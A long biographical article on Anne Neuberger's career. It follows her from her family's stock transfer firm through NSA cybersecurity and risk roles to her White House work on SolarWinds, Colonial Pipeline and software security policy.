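# Anne Neuberger: her career at the NSA, in the White House and since

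## How did Anne Neuberger get from finance to the NSA?

Anne Neuberger (born 1976) is a former US national security official who now works in venture capital. She began her career in her family's stock transfer business, entered government in 2007 and stayed until January 2025. For most of that time she worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the US government's most sensitive systems. She then served in the White House under President Joe Biden. Columbia SIPA's *Anne Neuberger*, a current biography from her old graduate school, lists her as general partner and head of global affairs at Andreessen Horowitz.

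Her main posts up to December 2026 are these:

- 1994–2007: American Stock Transfer & Trust Company, finally as senior vice president of operations
- 2007–2008: White House Fellow at the Department of Defense
- To 2009: deputy chief management officer of the Navy
- 2009–2014: NSA, working on the launch of US Cyber Command and then on relations with industry
- 2014–2019: NSA chief risk officer, then a senior post in its intelligence operations
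- October 2019 to early 2021: first director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate
- January 2021 to January 2025: deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology
- From August 2025: senior adviser at Andreessen Horowitz, and from June 2026 general partner

### Two missions in one agency

The NSA monitors communications around the world to collect intelligence, and it also protects the US government's own communications. Columbia Business School's *A Safer World* (2016), a profile that relies largely on Neuberger's own account, mentions both jobs, but they can conflict. If NSA analysts find a vulnerability (a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use) in a phone that both foreign diplomats and American officials carry, the agency can keep it secret and read the diplomats' messages, or it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix the phone for everyone, including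 the diplomats. The same problem arises with knowledge about attackers. If the NSA publishes what it knows about a hostile group's tools, anyone can block them, but the group learns that it has been watched and changes its tools.

Outsiders have had trouble seeing how the government makes such choices. In *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA*, a 2014 Al Jazeera report reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service, the lawyer Jennifer Granick complained that there was no "known, transparent, concrete, established methodology" for getting security information to the people who needed it.

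The NSA and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, both belong to the Department of Defense, and in the years covered here one officer led both. That officer, General Keith Alexander, described Cyber Command's specific charge as directing the security, operation and defence of the department's information systems in *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), a House Armed Services Committee hearing transcript. The president uses the National Security Council (NSC) to coordinate foreign, defence and intelligence policy, but the NSC commands neither the NSA nor Cyber Command. Its White House staff try to get the departments to agree.

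### Stock transfers and Columbia

Neuberger graduated in 1997 from Lander College for Women, a division of Touro College in New York, with a finance degree that included a good deal of computer science. Columbia Business School says she joined the family firm after the degree, but according to her official biography from about 2013, Common Criteria's *Ms. Anne Neuberger*, she worked there as a software programmer from 1994. The two accounts are compatible if she worked during the day, since she described Lander as a night school in a 2015 NPR profile, South Carolina Public Radio's *At The NSA, A Rising Star's Commitment To Faith*.

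American Stock Transfer & Trust handled the paperwork of share ownership for about 2,000 publicly traded companies, including paying dividends, counting shareholders' proxy votes and processing mergers. Neuberger became its chief information officer in 2003 and led a team that automated the granting and exercising of stock options and put share purchases online. As senior vice president of operations from 2005, she managed the takeover of Wachovia Bank's corporate trust business. These details come from the official biography. The White House (2007) independently confirms her title of senior vice president in its list of that year's fellowship finalists.

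She had meanwhile started at Columbia Business School in the autumn of 2000, took the spring off after the birth of her first child, and came back in the autumn of 2001. After the September 11 attacks, the commute from Brooklyn to campus became too long, so she took a year out and went back to work. By her account, she spent much of that year thinking about how the world had changed. She then added a master's in international affairs to her MBA. She concentrated on energy and security in the Persian Gulf, learned Arabic and French, and finished both degrees in 2005. One of her former international affairs professors later told her about the White House Fellowship.

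Neuberger told Columbia Business School that moving into government through the fellowship was her way of "starting to repay a debt to this country". Seven of her eight great-grandparents died in Nazi camps, and her father came to the United States as a refugee from Communist Hungary. According to the NPR profile, the September 11 attacks prompted the move.

### A year at the Pentagon, then the Navy

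White House Fellows spend a year as full-time paid assistants to senior officials. According to the White House, their duties range from drafting a cabinet secretary's speeches to chairing meetings between agencies, often on subjects they have never worked on. A newsletter from White House Fellows (2007) records that Neuberger's class began on 1 September 2007 and that she went to the Department of Defense, where, according to her official biography, she worked for the defence secretary, Robert Gates.

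According to the Columbia profile, she worked for him on speeding up the purchase and delivery of mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, heavily armoured trucks that protect soldiers from roadside bombs, and on incentives for recruiting linguists. The profile also calls her the first woman to serve as a White House Fellow to a secretary of defence. These claims are plausible, but a one-year fellow joins programmes that many other people are already running, and the profile doesn't show how much difference she made.

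Neuberger next became the Navy's deputy chief management officer, a new post, and a special adviser to the Navy secretary. According to the congressional auditor GAO, Congress had recently told each military department to make its under secretary a chief management officer, as part of a wider attempt to improve the Pentagon's business operations. Her official biography lists responsibility for guiding the Navy's large shared IT programmes but gives no results. She cannot have held the post for much more than a year, because her fellowship ran into 2008 and she joined the NSA in 2009.

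### Cyber Command and the technology firms

Neuberger first served at the NSA on the team that planned and set up Cyber Command. The biography describes her as a member of that team, not its head.

She then became special assistant to the NSA director for the Enduring Security Framework, a forum in which the government and large technology and defence companies work on shared security problems. Columbia Business School says that she led the framework's working group, but she did not found the framework. In an email to Eric Schmidt of Google (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012), Alexander wrote that the deputy secretaries of defence and homeland security had launched it with 18 chief executives "about three years ago", or around 2009. CISA (2024), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, also gives 2009, while an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2012) puts the launch at the end of 2008.

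Two or three times a year, the chief executives came to Washington for classified briefings. At one in the spring of 2010, a participant told NPR, officials said, "We can turn your computer into a brick." Alexander's email gives an example of the work that followed such briefings. Over 18 months, Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had secured the BIOS of business computers, the built-in software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Alexander mentioned only "a threat in that area", but the 2010 warning fits an attack on the BIOS, because a computer with a wrecked BIOS will not start. By early 2012, another group that included Google and Apple had begun working on mobile devices.

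In the BIOS work, the government put its protective mission first, giving up some secrecy to get a weakness repaired. The work overlapped with Neuberger's time on the framework, but her biography credits her only with a "deep and effective partnership" across many initiatives and does not link her to this one.

### The Defense Industrial Base pilot

The biography is more specific about a second project, the Defense Industrial Base pilot, which it says Neuberger led. In this 2011 trial, the government gave classified threat data to internet providers so that they could protect military contractors. The defense industrial base is the Pentagon's name for the private companies that design, make and supply equipment and services for the US military. In August 2011, the deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, said that intruders had taken terabytes of data from these companies over the previous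 decade, including some about aircraft avionics and satellite communications.

The NSA knew things about the intruders that the companies did not, and could not publish them without tipping the intruders off. So the government passed the secrets to a few providers that already carried the contractors' traffic. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cyber Security Division Joint Cybersecurity Services* (2012), which the Department of Homeland Security wrote as it took over part of the work, explains the method:

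1. The Department of Defense gave the providers classified indicators, which are clues to a known or suspected attack. An indicator can be a domain name, an internet address, a detail in an email header, the fingerprint of a malicious file or a distinctive string of characters.
2. The providers loaded signatures into their systems. A signature is machine-readable code that spots an indicator in passing traffic. Some came ready-made from the NSA; under the 2012 arrangements the providers built them from the indicators.
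3. The signatures drove two defences. With "sinkholing", the provider blocked traffic to malicious domains, so that hostile software already inside a contractor's network could not reach its operators there. With email filtering, the provider quarantined infected messages on their way in.
4. When a signature matched, the provider told the contractor. Under the 2012 rules it could also tell the government that a detection had occurred, with few details, if the contractor agreed.

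The providers were AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, and the contractors included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011). Nextgov counted 15 contractors at the start; later reports give 17 or about 20.

EPIC, a privacy group that sued for the programme's records, described it as a scheme to monitor all traffic flowing through certain providers to the contractors. Lynn responded to such worries in Dark Reading's *DoD expanding contractor cybersecurity program*, saying the government was "not monitoring, intercepting, or storing any private sector communications". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the providers inspected the traffic using the NSA's data and the government did not handle it itself.

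About halfway through the 90-day trial, Lynn said that the pilot had revealed hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, a report for the Pentagon's press service.

The evaluation was much less favourable. A Pentagon spokeswoman had promised an "independent evaluation", as ExecutiveGov reported, and Carnegie Mellon University carried one out for the department. The Pentagon did not release it, so the findings given here are second-hand. They come from Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012), which summarised a Washington Post story. Of 52 incidents of malicious activity detected during the trial, only two (about 4 per cent) were detected using the NSA's data. The study also found that providers could handle classified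 material and that the sharing arrangement was workable.

Lynn's figure of hundreds and the study's figure of two may not measure the same thing, since one incident can involve many attempted intrusions. The study's count also doesn't show how serious the two incidents were, and a single theft of avionics designs could matter more than 50 routine infections. Still, the study deserves more weight than a progress report from the official promoting the programme, because it came later and from outside the department.

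Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, defended the pilot in Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012) as "one additional tool" for managing risk, but acknowledged that the study had found problems. Representative James Langevin, who co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, concluded from the study that signatures alone would never be enough. At the March 2012 hearing, Representative Mike Conaway asked how the government could tell whether the companies already knew its secrets. Alexander said that officials could see from a company's defences whether it already had a given signature, and that a fuller answer would have to be classified. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better* reported that he also conceded early shortcomings in how the government had shared the data, and said that the Pentagon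 had since applied the lessons.

The programme continued despite its test results. Homeland Security took over relations with the providers in January 2012, and that July DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* recorded that the pilot had become a permanent programme. By January 2013 it had become Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. An executive order the next month backed its extension to all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, and HSToday later reported that the department had opened it to any US-based organisation, public or private.

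The lasting part of the pilot was its set of rules for how a private provider could hold and use government secrets. Neuberger's official biography credits her with defining the first policy and legal framework for such sharing. Homeland Security documents confirm that the later programmes grew out of the pilot. The evidence that she led it comes from that biography and the Columbia profile. The officials who spoke for the pilot in public were Lynn, Rosenbach and Alexander.

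Neuberger continued to work with companies in her next post, as director of the NSA's Commercial Solutions Center. The agency had created the center in 2005 as its point of contact with commercial industry. The center sought help with the agency's more sensitive needs from private firms and from partners elsewhere in government and abroad. Neuberger was running it at some point after February 2013. In 2014, when many of those firms were angry over Edward Snowden's leak of NSA documents, the agency's new director, Admiral Michael Rogers, chose her as the NSA's first chief risk officer.

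## What did she do at the NSA from 2014 to 2021?

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists many classified documents about the agency's surveillance at home and abroad. Admiral Rogers took over as director the next year, when much of the public and several allied governments were angry with the agency. In response, he created the post of chief risk officer, which Neuberger took up in early October 2014, according to NSA (2014). A chief risk officer decides how an organisation identifies, rates and accepts risks. Neuberger had no background in risk management, as Tuttle (2015) noted in the introduction to an interview with her, *How the NSA's First CRO is Integrating Risk Management Into National Security*. Much of what the public knows about the job comes from that interview.

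The leak had exposed a weakness in how the NSA treated its own staff. The agency screened people strictly before clearing them for secret work and then trusted them, and after the September 11 attacks it had encouraged them to share information widely. Neuberger told a Washington conference that the agency had "reached a point where a single individual can cause catastrophic harm", according to Nextgov's *Post-Snowden, NSA Crafts New Plan to Protect National Secrets* (2015).

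The agency also had a problem with how it chose its operations. A review team set up by the president told the NSA to think harder about the wider harm spying could do to relations with other countries, to American business and to foreign customers' trust in US technology firms. An operation could be legal and run successfully for years, yet do the country more harm than good once it became public.

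### How the risk framework worked

The framework began with risk appetite, a business term for how much risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of a goal. Neuberger's team drew up principles, signed by Rogers, that set how much risk was acceptable for each kind of mission, based partly on the president's intelligence priorities. Stopping terrorist attacks ranked near the top, so the NSA would take more risk for that than to give policymakers a better picture of a less important country.

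The framework covered 11 areas of risk, including operations, partnerships, disclosure, US foreign policy, the US technology sector, and civil liberties and privacy. Each area had a working group of 10 to 20 people, and Neuberger asked her fellow executives to name experts whose judgement they trusted. The groups met weekly for two and a half months. They asked what had gone wrong before, what had made it likely and what had made it severe. They then listed the drivers of risk in each area and defined low, medium and high for each driver, so that different people would assess the same operation by the same definitions. Group members also helped test the models on real operations afterwards.

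The last set of questions was about whether the NSA should carry out an operation, which Neuberger told Columbia Business School applied "even for lawful activities". One was how the operation would look on the front page of a national newspaper, if the story were accurate and the NSA could explain its purpose. Another was whether it was the least intrusive way to get the information. Neuberger told HSToday that the agency's leaders had been going through the articles that followed Snowden's leak for clues to how Americans thought about their privacy and where they drew the line.

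An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a team wants to break into a telephone company in a friendly country through a flaw in American-made equipment. It starts with the purpose. If the target is a terrorist cell, the principles allow a good deal of risk. If the aim is to learn the country's position in trade talks, they allow much less. The team then rates the operation area by area:

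| Area | Possible rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Low | The team works remotely, with a tool it has used before |
| US foreign policy | High | Discovery would anger an ally |
| US technology sector | High | Foreign customers might stop buying American equipment |
| Civil liberties and privacy | Medium | The team would pick up some innocent people's calls |

The team then asks whether to go ahead. If the ally's police could supply the information, the break-in is not the least intrusive method. Otherwise, the team might limit the collection to a few phone numbers, which would lower the privacy rating. The terrorism case could well go ahead in that narrower form, but the trade case probably would not, even if both were lawful.

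The framework was weakest at the final comparison. Neuberger's rule was that an operation's value must always exceed its risk, but she admitted to Tuttle that measuring the value of intelligence was "certainly not at the quantifiable place". A bank can compare expected loss with expected revenue, while the NSA had to compare a set of ratings with a judgement about national security. The framework could ensure that officials asked the same questions every time, which is useful, but they still had to weigh value against risk themselves. It did not always push them towards caution either. Where staff seemed too comfortable, Neuberger said, the agency asked whether it was taking enough risk.

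Her measures of success were internal too. She wanted staff to know how to assess risk, leaders to know the agency's main risks, and the overall picture to stay up to date. None of these would show an outsider whether the NSA had dropped any operations. There was an independent check on efforts to reduce the insider threat, but it covered a separate set of security measures called "Secure the Net". An official report quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* found that these had some successes but "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing that threat.

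In August 2014, shortly before her appointment, Neuberger gave a public talk in San Francisco, *Inside the NSA* (2014), about winning back trust in the agency, which critics doubted could reform itself. She said her family history had taught her both to fear government overreach and to value what governments can do. Her parents were among the hostages Israeli commandos rescued at Entebbe in 1976. She described plans to extend some privacy protections to foreigners and to reform bulk collection, the gathering of records on large numbers of people at once.

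The audience's written questions were mostly hostile. One person asked how the public could trust reforms that had happened only because Snowden broke the rules. Others asked why the NSA had weakened encryption standards, or whether surveillance and security belonged in separate agencies. "You never use the word law", another wrote. The risk framework partly addressed the complaint that the agency ignored the wider effects of its work. It did not meet the demand for outside control, because NSA staff wrote the definitions and rated the operations, though Neuberger discussed the new procedures with academics, privacy advocates and technology companies.

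### The Russia Small Group

She then moved to the NSA's Operations Directorate, where by 2018 she was assistant deputy director and helped lead foreign intelligence and cybersecurity operations, according to her Aspen Ideas Festival biography.

General Paul Nakasone took command of both the NSA and Cyber Command in May 2018, with orders to make defending that November's midterm elections his priority. In 2016, Russian military intelligence had stolen and released Democratic Party documents, while staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had posed as Americans on social media and stirred up arguments about race and guns. In July 2018 Nakasone formed the Russia Small Group, a task force of 75 to 80 people from his two organisations. Neuberger led it with Timothy Haugh, then an Air Force major general, according to The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command tap new election security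 leaders* (2022).

In February 2019, the Washington Post revealed the campaign's best-known operation in a report that the Los Angeles Times (2019) also carried. Cyber Command, using NSA intelligence, had cut the Internet Research Agency's internet access on election day and for about a day afterwards. Officials said the aim was to stop the Russians from spreading doubt about the results during the count. Starting the previous October, American operatives had also messaged the company's staff and Russian military hackers to let them know that the United States had their real names. Some managers at the company were worried enough to start looking for leakers.

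All this came from anonymous officials, but President Donald Trump later confirmed that he had authorised the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump confirms cyberattack on Russian trolls to deter them during 2018 midterms* (2020). The Federal News Agency, a Russian outlet that journalists have tied to the same "troll factory", said that an attack on 5 November, the day before the vote, had disabled two hard drives in an office server and wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia. It stayed online and called the attack a "complete failure", according to Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's 'troll factory' says it was targeted* (2019). The agency had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the American officials had reason to play it up.

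Senator Mike Rounds credited Cyber Command with preventing "very serious cyber incursions". Buchanan (2019), in *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, was not convinced, because Russian hackers would almost certainly have broken in months before election day. He thought the Americans might have blocked a Russian campaign, at this one company or more widely, but Russia might equally have chosen to stay fairly quiet, perhaps to save its effort for 2020. He judged that the public evidence could not show which, and that still seems right. The strike probably disrupted one company for a day or two, which was all it had to do, but nobody outside government can say whether it affected the election. The company was active again by 2022.

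Neuberger's contribution is also hard to measure. Trump authorised the strike, Cyber Command carried it out and Nakasone led the wider effort. As the senior NSA figure in the task force, she was probably closest to the intelligence that made the strike possible. The NSA and Cyber Command made the task force permanent in 2019, as CyberScoop's *NSA's Russian cyberthreat task force is now permanent* reported, and later renamed it the Election Security Group.

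### A new Cybersecurity Directorate

In July 2019 Nakasone announced that Neuberger would head a new Cybersecurity Directorate and report directly to him. It opened on 1 October and in effect replaced the Information Assurance Directorate, which had protected the government's sensitive networks for decades. Rogers had merged that older directorate into the same one as the agency's spying for the sake of efficiency, but critics thought that defence had lost standing inside the agency and that the NSA had lost its main channel to Silicon Valley. A former defence official told Breaking Defense that Nakasone's change was "more a restoration of an older model than a transformational event".

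In the restored model, Neuberger put new emphasis on using what the NSA's spies learned about foreign hackers and declassifying it early enough for possible victims to act on it. She called this "operationalizing intelligence" in a Washington Post story carried by the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The old information assurance staff had protected systems, but the new directorate's stated mission was to "prevent and eradicate" threats.

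The directorate served the defence industry and the operators of national security systems, which handle classified information or are critical to military or intelligence work. NSA's *Strengthening the Front Line* (2019) listed the defence industry and the security of American weapons as the first priorities. The directorate also helped the Department of Homeland Security with critical private networks. In banking, Homeland Security would identify the systems most exposed to hackers, such as those that move large payments between banks, and the NSA would watch for foreign threats to them. Defence companies were open to the new directorate but waited to see what it would do.

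### The Windows flaw

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows, known by its catalogue number CVE-2020-0601, and named the NSA as its discoverer.

The flaw was in how Windows checked digital certificates. When a computer opens a secure website or installs a program, it checks a certificate that identifies the website's owner or the program's maker. The certificate contains a public key and the signature of an authority the computer already trusts. Only someone with the authority's secret key should be able to produce that signature.

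Some certificates rely on elliptic curves, using a standard curve and a standard starting point on it, G. The authority that issues them picks a secret number d and publishes the public key Q = dG. Nobody can feasibly work out d from Q and G. But Windows accepted certificates that supplied their own curve settings, without properly checking that these matched the standard ones. An attacker could therefore choose a new secret number d′ and calculate a different starting point G′ for which Q = d′G′. Windows still took Q to be the authority's public key, so the attacker could use d′ to sign certificates in the authority's name. The NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) told administrators to look for certificates whose curve settings only partly matched a standard curve.

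With a forged certificate, an attacker could pass off malicious software as a trusted company's product, or pose as a secure website and read the traffic. The flaw affected Windows 10, which ran on nearly a billion devices, and two versions of Windows Server. CISA gave most federal agencies ten business days to install the fix (ASIS International, *Prioritizing a Patch*, 2020). Neither Microsoft nor the NSA had seen anyone use the flaw in an attack.

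The Windows flaw could have been very useful to a spy agency. The NSA had exploited an earlier one for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft about it only after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool. The group published EternalBlue in April 2017. North Korea then used it in the WannaCry attack, and Russia used it in NotPetya. The attacks did tens of billions of dollars of damage to computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix.

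This time the NSA took the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several government departments weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open. "As soon as we learned of it, we turned it over to Microsoft," Neuberger said in an NBC report carried by Euronews (2020). KrebsOnSecurity (2020) noted that the agency declined to say when it had found the flaw, so outsiders cannot check the timing.

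Microsoft then asked whether it could name the NSA. Neuberger said that the agency thought hard before agreeing. "We've submitted vulnerabilities for a long time, but we've never permitted attribution," she told reporters, according to MIT Technology Review, and she said this had made it hard for others to trust the agency. SlashGear's *Today's Windows Security Update Is Historic* (2020) mistakenly called it the NSA's first such report to Microsoft, when it was only the first for which the agency had accepted public credit.

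Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had worked on cybersecurity in the White House, said that the NSA was only following existing policy by reporting the flaw. He was right, though publicly naming the NSA as the source was new and gave companies a case they could examine for themselves. But the NSA had picked the case, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* (2020) reported that Neuberger promised only to judge future ones on their merits. Outsiders still could not tell how many flaws the agency was keeping for its own use.

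### The first year and SolarWinds

The directorate's review of 2020, published in January 2021, focused on the presidential election and the pandemic. The directorate had helped 100,000 Defense Department staff work from home and had worked to protect vaccine research from hackers. For the election, it had given partner agencies almost 4,000 technical clues to possible intrusions and nearly 200 warnings that hackers had broken into an organisation's systems. These figures come from a summary by Nominet, a British internet company, and don't measure how many attacks the directorate prevented.

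The most concrete project was a six-month trial of protective DNS with five defence companies, run with the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center. Before a computer can connect to a domain such as example.com, it has to look up the numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). A protective service checks each request against a list of domains that hackers are known to use and withholds the address if it finds a match, so the computer of an employee who clicks on a bad link won't connect. The sinkholing in the 2011 contractor pilot had worked in much the same way.

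The service examined more than 4 billion requests, found some that led to 3,519 malicious domains and blocked over 13 million connections, or about one request in 300. A single infected computer can try the same domain thousands of times, so there could have been far fewer attacks than blocked connections. The figures also don't show how many of these domains the companies' own defences would have caught, a measure on which the earlier pilot had done badly. Nominet called the trial a success, but it sells this kind of service. The trial does show that the method could handle heavy traffic, and the method is cheap to extend. By 2023 the NSA's service was blocking 10 billion connections to malicious or suspicious domains in a year, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Blocked 10 Billion Connections to Malicious and Suspicious Domains*. This scale mattered because the industry had more than 100,000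 companies, many of them too small to have much security of their own.

In December 2020, a month before the review came out, the security company FireEye discovered one of the most serious intrusions the US government had suffered. Russian intelligence had entered federal agencies and private firms by hiding malicious code in genuine software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose products manage computer networks. The NSA and other agencies were still dealing with the damage when the review appeared, according to Nextgov's *NSA Cyber Directorate Touts Election, Pandemic Security Work in 2020 Review* (2021).

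The hackers had been active for most of the directorate's first full year, and a private company found them before the NSA did. Protective DNS would have helped little at first, because the hackers used a domain that nobody had yet flagged as malicious. Neuberger's directorate was only partly to blame, since Homeland Security was responsible for protecting the civilian agencies and the NSA did not monitor private networks inside the United States. Still, the argument for the directorate had been that foreign intelligence would give defenders early warning, and no warning of the year's most important Russian operation came in time.

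Neuberger left for the White House in January 2021, where responding to SolarWinds became one of her first tasks. Rob Joyce succeeded her at the directorate around the beginning of April, according to NSA (2021).

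## What did she do as deputy national security adviser?

President Biden created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology in January 2021, and Neuberger held it until three days before he left office. Axios' *Biden's three-headed cybersecurity team* (2022) noted that the Trump White House had abolished its cyber coordinator post in 2018.

Her job was to bring cyber and technology into decisions that other officials might have made without considering them. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger*, the transcript of an October 2021 event, she gave the example of 5G networks. American officials distrusted equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but their warnings were of little use to a poorer country that had no affordable alternative, so she worked on the problem with the deputy adviser for economics.

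### What she could and could not do

Neuberger ran an office of 14 people, according to a 2023 Bloomberg investigation. She could call departments together, ask them for information, press them to agree and prepare orders for the president to sign, but she could not open an FBI case, launch a Cyber Command operation or make a pipeline company buy better defences.

Congress had just created a second White House cyber job, the national cyber director. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The director also coordinates how departments carry out the national strategy, reviews their budget proposals and leads planning for major attacks, but may not direct military operations, intelligence work, diplomacy or criminal investigations. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concluded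 that these duties all amount to advising and coordinating, with no independent legal authority. Two White House offices could therefore claim to coordinate the same departments, though neither could give them orders.

Accounts differed on how Neuberger and the national cyber director would divide their work. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, Costello and Montgomery (2021), writing for the staff of the commission that had proposed the director's office, expected Neuberger to lead on writing strategy and the director to see that departments carried it out. Chris Inglis, a former NSA official who became the first director in July 2021, described a different division in SC Media's *How the Biden administration is structured to respond to threats in cyberspace*. He said that he would handle problems the government could solve inside cyberspace, for example by replacing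 software, and Neuberger would lead when a problem also called for diplomacy, law enforcement or the military. He admitted that the two roles had a "huge intersection".

### The clash with Chris Inglis

The arrangement began well. Neuberger had argued for Inglis's appointment, they met every week, and he went to her daughter's wedding. He resigned in February 2023, after less than two years, and Bloomberg reported that conflict with her was the main reason. Bloomberg based its report on five people familiar with his thinking and on emails, including one Inglis sent to a former colleague.

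Some of the complaints were small. John Costello, who had co-written the 2021 guide to the director's job and later became Inglis's chief of staff, said their office had learned from invited companies about a software summit Neuberger was leading. It also hadn't known about a letter on Russian cyberattacks that her staff sent to state governors. People familiar with the NSC's view replied that her staff had been rushing to meet a request from the president early in the Ukraine war.

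The serious dispute was over the national cybersecurity strategy, which Inglis's office had drafted. He wrote that Neuberger had told him she would support it, but that days later, on a weekend in December 2022, three deputies from cabinet departments called him to say she was asking them to "repudiate" it. Neuberger said she had called departments to find out their objections in advance so that a meeting wouldn't get bogged down, and that she would be surprised if anyone had taken this as a request to reject the strategy. She called Inglis's office "frequently unrealistic" about how the White House worked.

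Both accounts say she made the calls, but they differ on what she asked for, and Bloomberg could not corroborate Inglis's version. Collecting objections in advance is ordinary NSC work, but the author of a strategy would understandably take it badly from a colleague who had promised her support. The White House published the strategy on 2 March 2023.

Four people also told Bloomberg that Neuberger and Jen Easterly, the head of CISA, did not speak outside meetings and official functions. Easterly declined to comment. Kemba Walden, who took over from Inglis as acting director, told Cybersecurity Dive that she had seen no such tension during her own tenure. Neuberger said the discord had "little if any impact". That is hard to accept for the director's office, since it lost its first head. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, listed turf battles with the NSC among the reasons the office had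 been less effective.

### Taking charge of SolarWinds

On 9 February 2021, Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained of a "disjointed and disorganized response" to the SolarWinds intrusion and urged the agencies to name a leader, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021). The White House replied the next day that Neuberger had been leading the response since the inauguration, SecurityWeek reported.

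She briefed reporters a week later. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) for 17 February, about 18,000 organisations had downloaded the infected update, and investigators had so far found that the hackers had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The update gave the hackers a possible way into each organisation that downloaded it, and they chose which ones to target. Neuberger said they had launched the operation from inside the United States, which made it harder for the government to see.

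On 15 April, four months after the discovery, the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and announced sanctions, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

Neuberger's own best example of coordination was the response to another case that spring, in which hackers broke into tens of thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email system. She told the CSIS audience that the White House had brought private companies into the government's response group for the first time. The companies explained that many administrators couldn't install Microsoft's fix, because it worked only on servers that already had every earlier fix. Officials asked Microsoft to make this easier, and the company produced a tool that did the whole job in one click, without having to be ordered to.

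### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, reported a ransomware attack, in which malicious software locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. The company shut the whole pipeline to stop the infection spreading from its office computers to the systems that controlled the flow of fuel. Drivers in several states were soon queuing for petrol.

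Bloomberg credits Neuberger with leading the response to the Colonial hack, but the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (10 May 2021) shows that several agencies and officials shared the work. The Energy Department was the lead agency, the FBI was investigating, and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the homeland security adviser, spoke for the White House about fuel supplies. Neuberger dealt with the hackers and with ransomware policy. Colonial had hired its own experts and had not asked the government for technical help.

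Reporters asked her whether the company should pay. She called it a private decision and said the administration had no further advice for now. When one reporter pointed out that the FBI had told victims for years not to pay, Neuberger acknowledged this but said a company without backups could be in a difficult position. She was being honest about a gap in policy, as the government wanted companies to pay fewer ransoms but wasn't prepared to forbid them.

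Colonial did pay, and began restarting the pipeline on 12 May. The next day, Biden said that the criminals were probably living in Russia but that he did not believe the Russian government was involved (Rev, *Joe Biden Colonial Pipeline Incident Briefing Speech Transcript May 13*, 2021). In June the Justice Department recovered most of the cryptocurrency.

After Biden met Vladimir Putin that month, Neuberger led the American side of an expert group with the Kremlin. She told the CSIS audience that the Americans had passed on information about individual criminals and had seen "some initial steps". In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a leading ransomware gang. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the talks ended.

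### Naming Russia within days

On 15 and 16 February 2022, attackers flooded the websites of Ukraine's defence ministry and state-owned banks with traffic, while bank customers received text messages saying that cash machines were out of order. On 18 February, Neuberger publicly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022), the evidence was that known GRU infrastructure had sent large volumes of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. Britain named the GRU the same day, and Australia followed on 20 February.

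Neuberger called the speed of the attribution "very unusual". She said Russia relied on slow attribution, which gave it time to keep operating while other governments decided who was responsible. A quick public accusation would also make it harder for Russia to use the confusion as cover for an invasion.

This was an easier case than SolarWinds, because a flood of traffic is visible at once, whereas the SVR had spent months hiding. The attack also did little damage, as Ukrainian staff soon restored the sites. The accusation did not deter Russia, which invaded six days later. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. The United States and its allies did not blame Russia for the Viasat attack until May.

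### Using the government's buying power

Bloomberg credits Neuberger with crafting Executive Order 14028. Biden signed it on 12 May 2021, in the week of the Colonial shutdown, but most of it responded to SolarWinds. Neuberger had said in February that officials were working on about a dozen measures, of which perhaps eight would survive.

The president couldn't tell software companies how to write their products, but the government was one of their largest customers. Under the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described how to develop software securely, and suppliers that wanted federal contracts would have to confirm that they met its standards. The main demands on suppliers were these:

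- Control and monitor the systems on which they build software. The SolarWinds hackers had inserted their code while the company's computers were turning its source code into a finished program, where it was very hard to spot.
- Check code for known flaws and run a programme through which outsiders can report new ones.
- Provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the customer can look up which of its programs contain it.

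Agencies also had six months to encrypt their data and require a second proof of identity at login. A January 2022 memorandum, NSM-8, extended similar rules to national security systems.

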